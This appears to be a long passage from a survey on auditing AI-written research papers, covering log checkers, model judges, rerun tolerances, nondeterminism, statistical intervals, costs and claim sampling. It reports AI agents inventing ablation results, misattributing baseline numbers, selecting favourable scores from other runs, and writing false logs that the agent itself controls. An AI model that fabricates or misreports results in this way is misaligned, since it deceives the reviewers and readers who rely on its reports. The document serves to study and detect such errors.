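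Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on the rest of the benchmark and got results for 99 of the 135 submissions. Most of the others had result files too large to process within the time and storage limits. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra but only 14% of those in papers by Claude Opus 5.5, although 99% of Opus 5.5's values appear somewhere in its files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of Opus 5.5's uncertified claims. Some values were traceable but appeared in sentences full of numbers, and the agent had computed others while writing and never saved them, so the gap doesn't mean that most of Opus 5.5's numbers are wrong.

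### Asking a language model instead

A language model can recognise that two differently worded descriptions refer to the same result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the text around each claim and the three best-matching entries. The table compares the methods on 129 labeled claims not used for tuning, 94 of them traceable.

| Method | Claims accepted | Traceable among them | Share of all traceable claims found |
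|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and model agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

The checker's 54% is higher than it would be for a typical paper, again because the sample includes extra certified claims. Across all papers, the checker finds about a third of the traceable claims.

The model finds almost all the traceable claims with the same precision as the checker. But because it accepts more claims overall, it also accepted 19 of the study's 53 unsupported claims, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed numbers, which are the most important errors for a log check to catch.

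Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using the checker and the model together. The checker certifies the claims it can, and the model sorts the rest for a person to review. When the model labeled one of these remaining claims traceable, it was right 80% of the time, which is useful for deciding what to read first but too low for a final verdict. The two methods are not fully independent, since the model receives only the entries the checker ranks highest.

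A simpler kind of language model, which measures general similarity in meaning, did worse. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues used it instead of counting shared words, the checker certified 21 claims instead of 57, at a similar precision. They explain that the meaning of a name such as "rel_l2_std" depends on its exact parts. Changing "std" to "mean" makes it refer to a different statistic, even though the two names look alike.

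### Recording the source while writing

When an agent doesn't record which log entry a number came from, the checker has to guess. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that records the source as it writes. It tags each sentence that contains a number with a line in the experiment log, and a program then checks the number against that line. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed (98.1%), and a manual check found at most four real errors among the 12 failures.

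This rate isn't comparable with the checker's 23%, because ScientistOne's program does a much easier check. It reads a single line that the writing agent chose, and it accepts a difference of up to 5%. For a reported accuracy of 90%, any value between about 86% and 94% would pass, and that range is wider than many of the improvements that machine learning papers claim. The program also compares only the values, so if the agent took a number from the baseline and tagged the baseline's line, the number would pass. The tag would still help a human reader, who could go straight to the line and see which method it describes.

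In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose giving each claim its own log entry, linked to the evidence file and to the exact row and value the agent used. In their example, an agent reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points. A numeric checker would compare this figure with the linked value and mark the claim "unsupported" if the two differ. The paper describes the checker, but the team has not built it.

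### Logs as part of a submission

Journals and conferences could make log checks routine by requiring authors to submit their logs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* recommended in 2025 that they require both logs and code for papers by AI systems. In its experiment, a language model looked for four kinds of hidden error in such papers. The model was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about as often as a coin toss, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. It caught 67% of the real cases of selective reporting, up from 32%, because the logs contained the runs that the paper left out. The experiment supplied logs and code together, so it doesn't show how much the logs would help on their own. It also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that is now more than a year old.

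Writing about machine learning papers in general, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) argue in *Position* that conferences should ask for logs because they cannot get everyone to share code. Companies may want to keep their code private, and reviewers seldom read the code that is shared. The three researchers oversaw 74 recent conference submissions, of which 16 included code. Only 2 of the 48 reviews of those 16 submissions mentioned the code.

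Under one proposal, authors submit logs for every experiment behind a main claim. Each log identifies the table row or figure it supports and gives the dataset size, model size, computation used and training settings. It also includes the final metrics and a record of how the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) changed over time. Most researchers already record this information with free tools such as TensorBoard. Reviewers compare the logs with the paper and rate them consistent, inconclusive or inconsistent.

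Besides a wrong final score, logs can reveal a training run that doesn't match the paper's description. Suppose a paper describes ten passes over 50,000 images, or 500,000 training examples in total. If the log shows 10,000 steps with 64 images each, the run used 640,000 examples. The model was trained either for more passes or on more images than reported.

In a second step, authors also submit their model's predictions and the code that computes the metrics. A reviewer reruns only the metric code, so no model has to be trained. In a test with five experienced reviewers, a short script took about 5 minutes to check and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. This check would catch a faulty formula or a miscopied score, even though the reviewer never sees the model.

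Logs for ablations would be optional, which suits human authors with limited time but is a poor fit for papers by agents. In Miyai and colleagues' study, most of the invented results appeared in ablations and additional analyses.

### A log that the agent can edit

The main objection to relying on logs is that the author can change them. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors who forge results could forge the logs too, and that AI makes this easy. They see the proposal as a way to catch careless mistakes and to make fraud harder to excuse, since nobody can claim that a forged log was an accident.

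The objection is stronger when an AI agent writes the paper, because the same agent usually runs the experiments and controls the folder with the logs. It can produce a false log without editing anything afterwards. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker ignores the code, so a success rate typed into a script does not count as evidence. But if the script writes that rate to a JSON file under a suitable name, the checker can certify it. Yin and colleagues propose an append-only log, in which new entries never replace old ones. This preserves a project's history, but the first entry could still be false.

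A log can expose many ordinary errors even if it can be edited. The FARS results file contradicted the paper because nobody had made the two agree, and the misattributed numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample could be detected for the same reason. A conflict between a paper and its log is strong evidence of a mistake, since an agent has little reason to forge a log that contradicts its own paper. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reported numbers are correct, and its strength depends on who could edit the log.

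### What each check can settle

A log can show what happened in the original run, which a rerun may be unable to recreate. Meng and colleagues reran a program that assigns language models to graphics processors, written by another research system, AI Scientist-v2. The tuned program had scored 26.26, but the rerun scored 22.34 because an environment variable had a different value and the program skipped its tuning step. The rerun counted as a failure, though a log of the original run could have shown that the agent did obtain 26.26. In Shen and colleagues' study, a broken checkpoint blocked the rerun of the seven-seed pipeline, but a log might have shown whether the pipeline ever reached 32.24 decibels.

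Logs can also show how many variants an agent tried before it chose one to report. Rerunning the chosen variant would reproduce its score but show nothing about the others.

Only a rerun can show whether the submitted code still produces the reported number. An agent may change its code after saving a result, and the old log will then match the paper even though the code no longer produces that result. A rerun can also recover a value that the agent computed but never saved, which a log check cannot verify.

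Some errors are easiest to explain with both a rerun and a search of the files. Another AI Scientist-v2 paper on the same task reports a score of 25.39, but when Meng and colleagues reran the submitted program, it scored 22.79. They found 25.39 in a file of ablation results, where it belonged to a different version of the program. The system's writing model had received results from every stage of the project and picked the more favorable score. Checking only whether the number appeared in the files would have missed the error.

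## How close must a rerun come when results vary between runs?

When Meng and colleagues reran the AI Scientist-v2 program, it scored 22.79 instead of the reported 25.39, and a results file showed why. Smaller gaps are harder to judge. If a paper reports an accuracy of 85.3% and the rerun gives 84.9%, the paper may be wrong, or the code may give a slightly different result each time it runs (nondeterminism). The checker needs a tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as agreement. A sensible tolerance depends on why the results vary and by how much.

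### Random seeds and data order

A program that trains a neural network draws random numbers to set the starting weights, shuffle the training examples and often alter the examples slightly. The seed determines these numbers, so two runs with the same seed draw the same ones. Runs with different seeds produce slightly different networks.

How much results vary between runs depends on the task, and papers don't always make it clear. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five members of the team reproduced one result from each of 20 published papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI agent. One of the results was a classification accuracy of 56.97 ± 0.52%. The 0.52 could be a standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically fall from the average, or a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the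 average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the figure came from ten runs and 0.52 is the standard deviation, a new run should land within about 1.2 points of the average 95% of the time. If 0.52 is the standard error of those ten runs, a new run should land within about 3.9 points.

Evaluations of AI agents can vary much more. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) quotes a result for AIDE, an agent that writes machine learning code. AIDE won a medal in 16.9 ± 1.1% of 75 Kaggle competitions, where 1.1 is the standard error over 16 seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was therefore about 4.4 percentage points, so a single new run could plausibly give a result from 7% to 27%. A checker that used ±1.1 as its tolerance would reject about four out of five honest reruns.

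Fixing the seed removes this variation only if the program uses the random numbers in the same order. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which AI agents rerun the code of published papers and answer questions about the output. While revising it, Nadgir and colleagues found a question about a p-value from a bootstrap, a method that resamples the data many times. The script sets its seed at the beginning, so an agent that runs the whole script gets the expected answer, but one that runs only the bootstrap step gets a different answer each time. FabScore's agent could cause the same problem, because its instructions are to run the smallest command that would settle a claim.

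Small repairs to a program can also change the random numbers it uses. In another CORE-Bench task, a program crashed because its folder path was too long for the 16 parallel processes that load its data. Several agents fixed the crash by turning off parallel loading, and the program then gave the right answer. But each loading process usually draws its own random numbers, so the same fix could change the result of a program that alters its training images at random.

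### Floating-point arithmetic

Two runs with the same seed can still differ if they add the same numbers in a different order, because computers round the result of every addition. In single precision, a common number format with about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction before adding the 1, it gets 1.

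A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small calculations and then combines the parts. Some operations combine them in whatever order they finish, which can change from run to run. The order usually affects only the last few digits of the sum, but training feeds each result into the next step, often for many thousands of steps. The differences can grow, and two runs of the same experiment can produce networks with slightly different accuracies.

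Frameworks such as PyTorch have deterministic settings that fix the order in which numbers are added. With these settings and the same seed, software and hardware, a rerun gives identical numbers. The settings often slow the program down, and PyTorch stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. Results may still differ on another machine, because a different processor or library may split up the sum differently.

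People who rerun an experiment seldom have the machine it first ran on. *RECLAIM* reports that its computing cluster seldom matches the hardware and software of the papers it tests. Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on a server with one H200 processor, while the experiments for the AI Scientist's sample paper ran on H100s.

New software can also change more than the last few digits. One CORE-Bench question asks for a value from a curve that shows how many real cases a model detects at each rate of false alarms. Python 3.12 with recent libraries gives a different answer from the original, which was produced with Python 3.6. Repeating the run on the new machine wouldn't reveal the change, since every run could give the same new answer. The spread between runs on one machine therefore doesn't include differences between machines.

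### Language models and timings

Many experiments by agents send questions to a language model on a company's servers through an interface called an API. The model's replies to the same question can vary between runs even when the experimenter sets its temperature to zero, which should remove all randomness by making the model choose the most likely next word every time.

One reason results vary between runs is that the server processes requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers. The order affects the result because the processor rounds as it adds, and language models often use number formats with only two or three significant digits. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that word then affects the rest of the reply.

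Setting a seed doesn't help here, because the variation depends on how many other people are using the server. A provider can instead use routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. These are somewhat slower because they don't adapt the calculation to the batch. Someone who checks a paper through an API usually can't turn on such routines, but could use them with a local copy of an openly available model.

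The software that runs a model as an agent can also affect results. Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on their revised benchmark with two versions of Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for running coding agents. Accuracy was about 40% higher with version 0.122 than with version 0.130.0. With the later version, the agent ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much output. A paper that gives only the model's name therefore leaves out the software version, which can affect results far more than chance does.

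Timings rarely repeat exactly because they depend on the processor and on whatever else the machine is doing. One of the claims that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate FabScore is a training time of 37.42 seconds. A rerun on similar hardware could confirm that training takes about that long, but is very unlikely to take exactly 37.42 seconds. Another of their examples is an average increase of 42% in inference time, the time a trained model needs to produce an answer. A relative claim like this is easier to check on a different machine because the checker can time both models there, although the ratio may also depend on the hardware.

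### Rounding, percentages and prediction intervals

The strictest common rule requires the rerun to match the paper after rounding. This suits results that don't depend on chance, such as the number of dialogues in a training set, which was one of the 20 results in Nadgir and colleagues' experiment. The correct count was 8,438, and any other would be wrong. But the rule would reject most honest results from newly trained networks.

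A tolerance set as a fixed percentage of the reported result is looser, but its size depends on how the paper expresses that result. Under ScientistOne's 5% rule, a rerun can differ from a reported accuracy of 85.3% by up to 4.3 points in either direction. The same model has an error rate of 14.7%, and 5% of that is only 0.7 points. A rerun with an accuracy of 83% would therefore pass if the paper reported accuracy and fail if it reported error.

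A prediction interval uses the variation in the results themselves. It gives the range in which one new run should fall, usually with 95% probability:

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of $n$ runs and $s$ is their standard deviation. The 1 under the square root accounts for the variation of the new run, and $1/n$ accounts for the uncertainty of the average. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. It is large when $n$ is small, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the true spread.

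Suppose three runs give accuracies of 85.1, 85.6 and 85.2. Their average is 85.3 and their standard deviation is 0.265. For three runs, $t$ is 4.30, so the 95% prediction interval for a new run is 85.3 ± 4.30 × 0.265 × 1.155, or about 85.3 ± 1.3. With ten runs and the same standard deviation, $t$ falls to 2.26 and the interval narrows to about ± 0.6. Even with unlimited runs, the interval would be about ± 0.5, because the new run would still vary.

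| Rule | Range that agrees with 85.3 |
|---|---|
| Match after rounding | 85.25 to 85.35 |
| Within 5% | 81.0 to 89.6 |
| Prediction interval from 2 runs | 81.2 to 89.4 |
| Prediction interval from 3 runs | 84.0 to 86.6 |
| Prediction interval from 5 runs | 84.5 to 86.1 |
| Prediction interval from 10 runs | 84.7 to 85.9 |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that their results follow a bell curve, which three runs are too few to confirm. It also assumes that the number being checked comes from a single run. If the paper reports an average over $m$ seeds, the square root becomes $\sqrt{1/m+1/n}$. With three seeds in the paper and three reruns, the range in the example is about ± 0.9 instead of ± 1.3.

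A confidence interval for the average is too narrow for judging a new run. For the three runs above, it is about ± 0.7, and many correctly done reruns would fall outside it.

An interval wide enough to allow for chance can also include wrong results. If the baseline in the example scores 84.3, an agent could report that score as its own method's and still be inside the three-run interval. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a system that turns a paper's code into a package others can rerun. The system compares numbers with observed runs and their variability. A separate Auditor also checks the evidence from execution, because numbers can match even when one measurement has been substituted for another.

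Authors can also state a tolerance before the check begins. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) asked authors to do this for results that may not repeat exactly. Luo also judges reruns against a preset tolerance.

### Prediction intervals in CORE-Bench

Siegel and colleagues used prediction intervals to grade the agents' answers in CORE-Bench. They took 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from Code Ocean, a site that hosts code that others can run. They ran each paper's code three times by hand and computed a 95% prediction interval for each numerical answer. An agent passes a task only if all its answers about that paper are correct.

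CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can run a paper's code correctly, not whether the paper is right, so its reference values come from the three manual runs rather than from the paper. To test a paper written by an agent, someone would rerun the code several times and check whether the paper's number falls inside the resulting interval.

Only 17 of CORE-Bench's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. Siegel and colleagues excluded code with highly variable results and code that ran for 45 minutes or more. This made the benchmark practical, but it means CORE-Bench provides little evidence about how well three-run intervals work for large training runs. Each interval also has a 5% chance of excluding a correct answer, so an agent that ran everything correctly would still fall outside the interval on about 0.85 of the 17 variable questions on average.

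For the other questions, if three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width, so an agent can fail because of a difference in the last decimal place. Nadgir and colleagues found grading errors in seven tasks, some of them caused by floating-point differences or rounding. In one type of error, the reference answer came from a figure that showed a rounded accuracy, so an agent that copied the full value from a text file failed. The revised grader adds a small margin at both ends of the interval and accepts unrounded answers.

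Three identical runs also don't prove that a result never varies. Siegel and colleagues' three runs agreed on which line on a plot was highest at a certain point, but several agents later gave other answers without any obvious mistake. Two further runs showed that the answer did vary. If a program gives a different answer one time in five, three runs will all give the more common answer about half the time.

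For the 20 published papers, Nadgir and colleagues combined rounding with a prediction interval. The person or agent first rounds the new result to as many decimal places as the paper gives. If it still differs from the paper's number by more than about 0.00000000002, an allowance for floating-point error, the person or agent must run the code two more times. A short function then computes the 95% prediction interval from the three results.

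The next instruction is to check whether "the reproduction value" falls within the interval. Taken literally, this test can't fail, because none of three values can lie more than 1.15 standard deviations from their average, and the interval extends almost 5 standard deviations on each side. The team presumably meant to check whether the paper's value falls within the interval, which is a useful test.

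For 18 of the 20 papers, at least one attempt matched the published result within this tolerance: all ten in social science and eight of the ten in machine learning. Of the other two, one gave no usable result, and one, on a Basque language model with a reported score of 30.26, gave a result that didn't match. Human authors wrote these papers, and the team chose them partly because they looked likely to run. Two or three people attempted each paper, so counting a single match as success also makes the result look better than it would with one attempt each.

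### No stated tolerance in FabScore or ReAgent

FabScore leaves the agent to judge how large a gap is acceptable. The prompts published by Chen and colleagues contain no numeric tolerance and no instruction to repeat runs. The rule that a wrong number is a result fabrication "regardless of the scale" covers very large gaps, such as a reported 0.742 when the code gives 0.007, but it doesn't specify how the agent should treat a small gap, such as the one between 85.3 and 84.9.

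ReAgent's definition of Matched doesn't set a numerical tolerance either. Without a written rule, the checker can reach different verdicts on the same pair of numbers in different sessions, and readers can't tell how much variation it allowed. Still, a single tolerance is unlikely to suit accuracies, image quality and training times alike, and an experienced researcher might judge most cases sensibly without one.

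The missing tolerance probably has little effect on FabScore's main result. Only about 21 of the result fabrications it found conflicted with a new run instead of a saved file. If random variation explained all 21, the share of claims that FabScore calls fabricated would fall from 21.2% to 20.9%. The share of papers with at least one fabrication could change more, since one claim is enough to put a paper in that group. A lenient agent could also have verified some wrong numbers, and the 21 don't include those cases.

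### Testing a gain of one point

Machine learning papers often claim improvements about as large as the variation between runs. Suppose a paper reports 84.3% for a baseline and 85.3% for a new method. The checker reruns the new method once and gets 84.5%.

If three earlier runs showed the same spread as in the example, the interval for the new method is 84.0 to 86.6, so a rerun score of 84.5 agrees with the paper. But if the baseline varies as much, its interval is 83.0 to 85.6, which also includes 84.5. The rerun is therefore compatible with both a real gain of one point and no gain.

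With ten earlier runs of each method, the intervals narrow to 84.7–85.9 and 83.7–84.9. The same rerun now conflicts with the reported score and looks like a baseline result. Without earlier runs, the checker can't compute either interval, and one rerun can't show how much results vary.

The checker can get a clearer answer by testing the gain directly. If it runs each method with three new seeds, and both methods have a standard deviation of 0.265, the uncertainty of the difference between their averages is about ± 0.6. The checker could then distinguish a measured gain of 1.0 from zero. This takes six runs, but it tests the claim readers care about most. Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the uncertainty further if seeds that help one method tend to help the other.

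Some programs only load a saved model and score it on a fixed test set. Such a program may return exactly 85.3 every time, which confirms that one model's score. The checker has to repeat the training to find out whether the method would improve a newly trained model.

### False alarms across a whole paper

FabScore extracts about 48 claims from an average paper. Suppose a paper contains 48 correct and independent claims, and the checker tests each one against a 95% prediction interval. Each claim then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The average number of false alarms is 48 × 0.05 = 2.4, and the chance of at least one is

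$$1 - 0.95^{48} \approx 0.91$$

If one failed claim were enough to reject a paper, this checker would therefore have a 91% chance of rejecting an honest one.

This problem affects only tests that involve random variation. A reported number should match the value in the original log after rounding, however many numbers the paper contains. Most of the wrong numbers FabScore found conflicted with saved files, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

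One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of claims, here 48, which allows each claim a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the paper at or below 5%, but it makes the intervals much wider. In the accuracy example, the three-run interval grows from ± 1.3 to about ± 9.5 points, so almost any result would pass. With ten runs, the corrected interval is about ± 1.3 points, so the correction is practical only if the checker can repeat each experiment many times.

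Before running anything, the checker can also choose one main comparison, such as the gain stated in the abstract. A single test keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% and lets the checker use its computing time for extra seeds on that result. It can use log checks for the other numbers. The choice has to come first because a checker that looks through 48 results and then picks the most suspicious one has in effect tested them all.

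A third option is to repeat only the failed tests with fresh seeds. If the two rounds are independent, a correct claim fails both with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Across 48 claims, the chance of at least one double failure is about 11%, down from 91% with a single round. But new seeds help only when the first rerun was unusual. If the paper's number came from an unusually lucky run, the claim will keep failing, even if the agent reported the number honestly. In that case, rerunning the code with the original seed may show that the code did produce the number.

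The 91% figure also holds only if the claims are independent, and claims in one paper rarely are. A table may list the accuracy, precision and F1-score of the same trained model, so one unlucky run can affect all three. Several comparisons may use the same baseline, so an unusually low baseline score makes every gain look larger.

When numbers share a run, their false alarms occur together, although the average stays at 2.4 per paper. Suppose the 48 numbers come from 12 independent runs, with four numbers from each run that always pass or fail together. The chance of at least one false alarm falls to 46%, but false alarms then come four at a time. A checker should treat those four failures as evidence from one run, and repeat that run before deciding that the paper is wrong.

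## What does a rerun cost, and what goes unchecked?

Testing a one-point gain can take six runs or more, so the time and money a single run takes largely determine how much of a paper anyone will check. Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on a single graphics processor but don't report the hours or dollars it took. Shen and colleagues give no cost for ReAgent in their main text. Other studies report costs for parts of the work, such as repeating the experiments, running the checker's language model and repairing code that won't start.

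### Repeating the experiments

The average PaperBench script finished in 5.5 minutes, far below the 12-hour limit that Starace and colleagues set. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can reproduce biological AI tools, uses a cloud price of $1.624 an hour for a machine with a graphics processor. At that price, the average PaperBench rerun would cost about 15 cents and a full 12-hour run about $19.

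The scripts were probably short because agents in early 2025 left little to run. OpenAI's o1, with up to 12 hours per paper, scored 43% on the requirements about code, 4.5% on those about execution and 0% on those about results.

Agents now run much larger experiments. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system that studies post-training, the further training of a language model after its initial training. One four-day research campaign used 3,086 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), which cost about $10,800 at $3.49 an hour. The agents' own model calls cost another $1,074, or 9% of the total. Repeating the whole campaign on a single processor like FabScore's would take more than four months, if the work fitted on one processor.

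A checker rarely needs to repeat everything, because a campaign includes abandoned ideas and variants that never reach the paper. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours designing neural networks. The median substantive run took about 2.5 hours, which would cost less than $9 at the price given in *Athanor*. Most of the GPU-hours went into large validation runs on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million images. A checker could therefore repeat a typical run cheaply, but would pay much more to repeat the large runs that tested the findings at scale.

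### The checker's model calls

The language model that reads the paper, plans the runs and judges the output also costs money. *ReproRepo* (2026) has agents audit the repositories of conference papers and compares their findings with problems that users reported on GitHub. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes a system that assesses whether social science papers are reproducible. The table lists the costs of both, along with those of two benchmarks in which agents build their own versions of published work.

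| Work | Study | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a repository (model calls only) | *ReproRepo* | $1.26–1.53 |
| Assessing a social science paper | *PaperRepro* | $1.93 |
| Grading only the code of a replication | Starace and colleagues | about $10 |
| Grading a full replication | Starace and colleagues | about $66 |
| Attempting to reproduce a biological AI tool | *ReproBAIT* | $21.06 ($10.32 model calls, $10.74 GPU) |

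PaperBench's grading is expensive because each paper has about 416 requirements, and the model receives the paper, the full list and the relevant files each time it grades one. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), compared with roughly one million for a ReproRepo audit. A stronger grader, o1, cost $830 per paper and was barely more accurate than the $66 one. Both prices are from March 2025 and were already below the $1,200 that Starace and colleagues estimate for a human expert working 12 hours at $100 an hour.

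They also estimate that having an o1-based agent write the replication cost $400 per paper. A rerun avoids this cost because the code already exists.

The choice of model can change the cost more than the choice of task. In *ReproBAIT*, an average attempt at the cheapest task cost $2.33 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22.65 with Claude Opus 5, almost ten times as much. On the most expensive task, an average attempt with Opus 5 cost $54.28. Part of the difference between the models comes from the graphics processor, which costs money for as long as the agent keeps its machine.

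### Repairs and repeats

Failed attempts cost money too. *FactReview* (2026) describes a peer-review system that runs a paper's code to test its claims. For the 14 papers with at least one completed experiment, computing time for the runs made up 71.5% of the total cost, including failed attempts and repairs.

Many failures happen before the experiment starts. The system in *PaperRepro* sometimes gave its lowest score to papers whose correct score indicated a successful run. In 14 of these cases the setup had failed, usually because of missing libraries, incompatible versions or unclear instructions. In 7 others the system had started with the wrong script or run the scripts in an order that couldn't work. Only one case was a timeout, so a longer time limit would have helped very little.

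A simple formula combines the parts:

$$C = M + p\,(h_0 + r\,h)$$

Here $M$ is the cost of the model calls, $p$ is the price of a GPU-hour, $h_0$ is the time lost to setup and failed attempts, $r$ is the number of runs and $h$ is the length of one run. Suppose the model calls cost $10, a GPU-hour costs $3.49 and setup takes two hours. A single 2.5-hour run then costs about $26 in total. Comparing two methods with three seeds each takes six runs and costs about $69.

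If each run takes 50 hours instead, one run costs about $190 and six cost about $1,060. For short experiments, a cheaper model or a cleaner repository saves a noticeable share of the cost. For long ones, almost all of the cost is training time, which must be paid for again with each repeat.

### What missing files and small budgets hide

Many papers lack the materials needed for a rerun. Of the 188 repositories Shen and colleagues started with, 79 lacked a dataset or checkpoint, 10 had no code and 3 had no report. ReAgent completed execution in 73 of the remaining 96 (76%), or 39% of the original 188. Codex, using the same language model, completed 60% of the 96. Most failures came from practical obstacles such as broken evaluation scripts and missing data.

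Even a completed run may not produce a number that a checker can compare with the paper. *FactReview* traces 28 papers with code. Nine got stuck during preparation and 5 during execution. In 3 more, the system couldn't recover the metric from the output, and in another 3 it couldn't match the result to the paper's claim, which left only 8 that provided usable evidence.

FabScore could not verify 28.8% of the claims it examined, or about 14 per paper. Chen and colleagues attribute this to missing code and to the agent's limits, including its inability to repeat experiments that take too long. They don't report how many claims each cause accounts for.

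The 27 submissions accepted to Agents4Science account for about 1,670 of the roughly 2,010 unverifiable claims. In those submissions, 68.5% of claims were unverifiable, compared with 1.7% for FARS, so a low number of detected errors is weak evidence that the Agents4Science papers are sound. Across all the papers, FabScore marked 21.2% of claims as fabricated. If it was right about those, the true share of wrong claims is between 21.2% (if every unverifiable claim is correct) and 50% (if every one is wrong).

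Budget limits can exclude more results than missing files do. In the conference audit by Dong and colleagues, the agent tried to reproduce 133 results and ran 48. Its most frequent tag, applied to 68 results from 27 papers, was "blocked_budget", meaning a full reproduction would have exceeded the available time or resources. The agent judged that four out of five failed runs required no action from the authors, so a failed run in this audit usually gave little evidence about the paper.

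More computing time doesn't always help. *RECLAIM* gave agents 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100 processor, depending on the paper. One of its four agents, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used 42% of the time on the 8-hour papers but only 13.5%, or about 13 hours, on the 96-hour papers. Its average audit score fell from 6.00 to 3.33. The 96-hour papers may have been harder, but the agent left most of its time unused, so a bigger allowance alone would probably not have improved its results.

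Large training runs, private datasets and big checkpoints all make a rerun less likely, so failure rates from completed reruns mainly describe small experiments with public data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their rates to the repositories they could audit.

### Cheaper checks and what they miss

Checkers usually limit reruns, as FabScore does, by reading the code and logs first and rerunning experiments only for claims that these don't settle. A checker that never ran any code would have missed about a tenth of the result fabrications that FabScore found.

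A log check by an ordinary program is even cheaper, but the one by Alfaqeeh and colleagues certifies only 23% of claims. If reruns had to settle all the others, the log check might not save any runs, because one training run often produces several numbers.

Some evaluations skip execution. Starace and colleagues offer a version of PaperBench that grades only the code, which reduces the grading cost by about 85% and needs no graphics processor. For o1, the code-only scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the full scores, so they account for only about 23% of the variation in them. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) nevertheless used a reduced set of papers from this version, because the full benchmark takes so much time and computing power. It also stopped its agents after one hour, since earlier agents had improved little beyond that point. This may not hold for newer agents. In *ReproBAIT*,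 the average attempt occupied its machine for about 6.6 hours, including setup.

Starace and colleagues also tried grading whole groups of requirements at once. On one submission, this cut the cost of grading to a tenth and changed the score only slightly. They saw poor results in other cases, however, and call the method experimental.

If the agent saved a checkpoint of its trained model, a checker can load it and repeat only the final test, which usually takes minutes or hours instead of days. The checker can then catch a miscopied score or a faulty metric, but can't confirm that the training described in the paper produced the model. This method also needs a working checkpoint, which ReAgent lacked in the PSNR case.

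**Repeating the start of training.** Suppose training takes 40 hours and 50,000 steps, and the log records the loss at every step. Repeating the first 1,000 steps takes about 48 minutes and costs less than $3 at $3.49 an hour, while the full run costs about $140. With the same seed and similar hardware, the new losses should stay close to the old ones at first, until small rounding differences grow. A clear gap could mean that the original run used different data, a different learning rate or a different model. This check doesn't test anything after the first 1,000 steps, including the final score and how the agent chose which checkpoint to report.

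A checker can scale down a rerun by using fewer test examples, a smaller model or a shorter training run. This is enough to find a large error, such as a classifier that guesses at random when the paper reports 85% accuracy, but not to distinguish small differences from noise. With 10,000 test examples, an accuracy of 85% has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.7 points from the choice of examples alone. With 1,000 examples, the margin is about ±2.2 points, which is too wide to check most claimed improvements.

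Codex made this mistake in Shen and colleagues' study when it simplified the Anchorage evaluation and judged a reproducible score of 99.42 unverifiable. ReAgent succeeded with the official evaluation, so the repository contained everything needed to test the score. Codex should have reported that it had not run the full test. A reader who sees "unverifiable" in the audit could easily conclude that the agent whose paper was audited had failed to provide its evidence.

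### Checking a sample of claims

A checker can also test a few claims at full scale and leave the rest. FabScore's averages suggest a useful example: a paper with 48 claims, of which 10 are wrong. If the checker picks $n$ of the $N$ claims at random, and $W$ of the $N$ are wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong claim is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-W}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The fraction is the chance that every claim in the sample is correct. It divides the number of samples that contain only correct claims by the number of all possible samples. With five claims from this paper,

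$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{38}{5}}{\binom{48}{5}} = 1 - \frac{501{,}942}{1{,}712{,}304} \approx 0.71$$

The checker therefore has a 71% chance of finding a problem while testing about a tenth of the paper. The chance falls quickly when fewer claims are wrong:

| Wrong claims out of 48 | 5 checked | 10 checked | 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 93% | over 99% |
| 5 | 44% | 71% | 94% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% | 66% |
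| 1 | 10% | 21% | 42% |

If only one of the 48 claims is wrong, the chance of finding it equals the share of claims checked, here 5/48. A 95% chance of finding it would require testing 46 claims, so sampling would save almost nothing. If ten claims are wrong, 12 tests are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The formula assumes that every test gives a correct and definite verdict. If three of the ten wrong claims cannot be verified, only seven can be caught, and the chance that five tests catch at least one drops from 71% to 56%.

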